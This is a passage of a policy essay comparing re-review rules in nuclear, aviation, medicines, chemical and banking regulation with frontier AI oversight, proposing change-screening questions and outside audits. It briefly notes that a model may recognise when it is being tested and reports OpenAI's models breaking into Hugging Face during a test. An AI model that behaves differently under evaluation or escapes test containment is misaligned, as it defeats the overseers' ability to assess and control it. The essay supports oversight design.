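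| **Aviation** | Type certificate for the design, then a certificate for each aircraft | Yearly inspection of small aircraft; airline checks by hours, flights and time | Approval of design changes; airworthiness directives | Failure reports and analysis of airlines' maintenance |
| **Medicines** | Three phases of trials, then approval | EU: every six months, then every year, then every three years. US: every quarter, then every year | Approval of major changes; reports of serious reactions within 7 or 15 days | Searches of health records and reported reactions |
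| **Chemical plants** | Company's review before start-up | Hazard study every five years; compliance audit every three | Review of every change except a replacement in kind; investigation within 48 hours | Company's own instruments and maintenance |
| **Banking** | Charter | Examination every 12 or 18 months; stress test every one or two years | New capital plan within 30 days of a material change; restrictions when capital falls too low | Examiners on site at the largest banks |

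All five industries have an entry in every column, but the entries are only loosely similar. A regulator must approve a reactor, an aircraft design or a medicine before it can go into use. The US chemical safety rule requires no such approval, and a bank that already has its charter can often begin a risky trading strategy without any test beforehand.

Scheduled reviews are also less dependable than they look. American reactors don't undergo the ten-yearly reviews common abroad, and aviation's fixed dates apply to individual aircraft, not to their shared design. Regulators keep permanent inspectors only at nuclear plants and large banks. In the other industries, companies collect most of the information themselves and pass on what the rules require.

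The duty to check again after a material change is the most consistent feature across the five industries, although they define such a change very differently. Flixborough and the 737 MAX are good evidence for this duty, because scheduled checks would probably not have prevented either disaster. The dangerous pipe at Flixborough was in use for only about two months, and an inspection of a new 737 MAX would have found the software working as Boeing designed it.

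Regulators also tend to make checks lighter after good experience. They do so explicitly for medicines and small banks, and the NRC gives the same reason for cutting its inspections. AI developers might ask for similar treatment after a few quiet years, but it isn't clear that their experience would be as good a reason for it.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

People who doubt the comparison with AI have a strong case, most obviously on speed. The NRC allows a year to review a large power increase at a reactor. Gomez and colleagues cite an average gap of 110 days between major AI models, so about three would come out during such a review. A developer that updates its products every week could not wait for that kind of approval each time.

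The older industries also know much more about how their products fail. The nuclear rule on changes depends on a safety analysis that describes the accidents engineers expect and the limits that should prevent them, so an operator can check whether a change makes one of those accidents more likely. No AI developer has a credibly complete list of the ways a frontier model could fail. The NRC's risk bands also rely on a numerical model of how a plant fails. If an AI company estimated that an incident had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in catastrophe, there would be little reason to believe the estimate.

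Accident statistics are another advantage that AI lacks. In 2018 American reactors had more than 4,000 reactor-years of experience, according to a trade group's letter that Power Magazine reported. If a particular kind of accident had never happened in that time, its rate would probably be below one in about 1,300 reactor-years. If four AI developers had each run frontier models for three years without a particular disaster, the same calculation would show only that its chance was probably below 22% per company each year. Developers get excellent statistics on common failures because people have so many conversations with their models, but those statistics are little help in estimating the chance of a rare catastrophe.

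The schedules in the table also depend on regulators' legal powers. The NRC can shut a reactor and the FAA can ground a fleet, but the American office that tests AI models before release can't block them. If a government copied the schedules without these powers, a company could receive a bad result and carry on as before.

Some critics worry more about the drawbacks of these regimes than about whether they would work for AI. Long approvals favour large companies that have the money to wait, and rules can outlive the technology they were written for. The NRC evidently accepts some of this criticism of its own rules. In September 2026, it proposed removing requirements it considers outdated and reducing routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The criticism is a good reason not to copy nuclear licensing in full, but it is a weaker argument against requiring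 engineers to write down why a change is minor, which takes a few minutes.

AI also has some advantages over the older industries. Every copy of a model has identical weights, which don't wear out, so evaluators don't have to inspect each copy the way mechanics inspect each aircraft. They can also rerun thousands of automated tests overnight, whereas nuclear operators can't cause a meltdown to test a reactor after an upgrade. A company that hosts its model can restore the previous version within hours, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months.

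But copying is dangerous too, because a fault in one copy of a model is present in all of them, and anyone who steals the weights can keep using them after the developer withdraws the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which a reactor can't do. Models are easy to retest, which is a reason to test them much more often, but a developer can repeat a misleading test as easily as a good one.

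### What AI developers can borrow

The intervals don't transfer to frontier AI, because ten years, five years and even 12 months suit how fast those industries change. The method for screening changes transfers better, because it doesn't depend on how often changes happen. A developer could adapt the nuclear criteria as follows.

| What the nuclear rule covers | A question for an AI developer |
|---|---|
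| **A known accident or failure becomes more likely** | Does the change make a harm in our last assessment noticeably more likely? |
| **Its consequences become worse** | Would that harm spread further or be harder to stop? |
| **A new kind of accident becomes possible** | Could the change cause a harm that our last assessment didn't consider? |
| **A design limit changes** | Would a model or agent exceed a limit on its abilities or access? |
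| **The method of evaluation changes** | Are we replacing a test or method that supported our last conclusion? |

Developers often have to replace tests because their models now score near the maximum, and a new test can make a model look safer simply because it measures something else. Under a rule like the nuclear one, a developer could adjust part of its existing method if the results stayed essentially the same or became more conservative, but it would need outside approval to switch methods.

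This screening can't find dangers that nobody has imagined, since the answer to the third question depends on what staff can think of. The NRC's provision for events that are "not well enough understood" usefully supplements it by letting an investigation begin before anyone has proved that the risk is high. Two of the NRC's screening criteria, unexpected interactions between systems and repeated failures, describe OpenAI's situation in early July 2026 quite well. A similar rule would have given OpenAI two reasons to bring in investigators before it restarted the tests.

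The nuclear rule covers tests and experiments as well as permanent changes. The 1986 Chernobyl explosion happened during a safety test, and OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face during a test. An AI developer should screen a dangerous-capability test as it would a product update, and have someone outside the testing team approve the containment before the test begins. These checks should apply even when the setup is temporary, as it was at Flixborough.

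Somebody also has to check the changes that a company calls minor. California lets developers largely decide for themselves what counts as a substantial modification, which gives them much the same discretion that Boeing's staff had. A developer could record why it called each change minor and send outside evaluators a list of these decisions every month or quarter, instead of every 24 months. The evaluators could then examine a random sample, so they wouldn't have to approve every update and the company couldn't know in advance which decisions they would question.

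The FDA's procedure for updating medical devices suits frequent changes better than its rules on medicines do. The maker of a device that uses AI can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. Updates within the plan need no new application, while anything outside it may need the usual review. Frontier developers could agree on similar plans with their evaluators, although these would be much harder to write because a general-purpose model has so many uses.

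Because experts are scarce, they should spend most of their time on what is new. In November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) narrowed the work of its independent advisory committee to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). AI evaluators could similarly leave routine updates to automated tests. But they would save less time than the nuclear experts, because a much larger share of what they see is new.

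EU medicines regulation has a sensible rule for lengthening the interval between reviews. The lighter schedule normally depends on experience with the particular medicine, so even a company with an excellent record has to report every six months on a new one. An AI developer could likewise review a model less often after a year of uneventful use but return to the shortest interval for its successor. Few frontier models would stay at the frontier long enough to benefit, so the rule would mostly help with cheaper, older models that companies keep selling, and it would free evaluators to work on the new ones.

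Silicon Valley Bank's missed stress test suggests that a company that grows or improves quickly shouldn't get a long transition period before its first full test, since fast growth is itself a reason to test it. The imagined recession in the 2022 test also suggests that if evaluators publish a yearly schedule and always test for the same dangers, a developer can pass every time and still fail because of a danger the tests left out.

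AI developers can adopt most of these practices without waiting for a law, but they can't give evaluators the independence that a nuclear inspector has. A nuclear plant's operator can't remove a resident inspector for asking difficult questions or require permission before the inspector talks to an employee. AI companies can still do both, because their evaluators are there by invitation.
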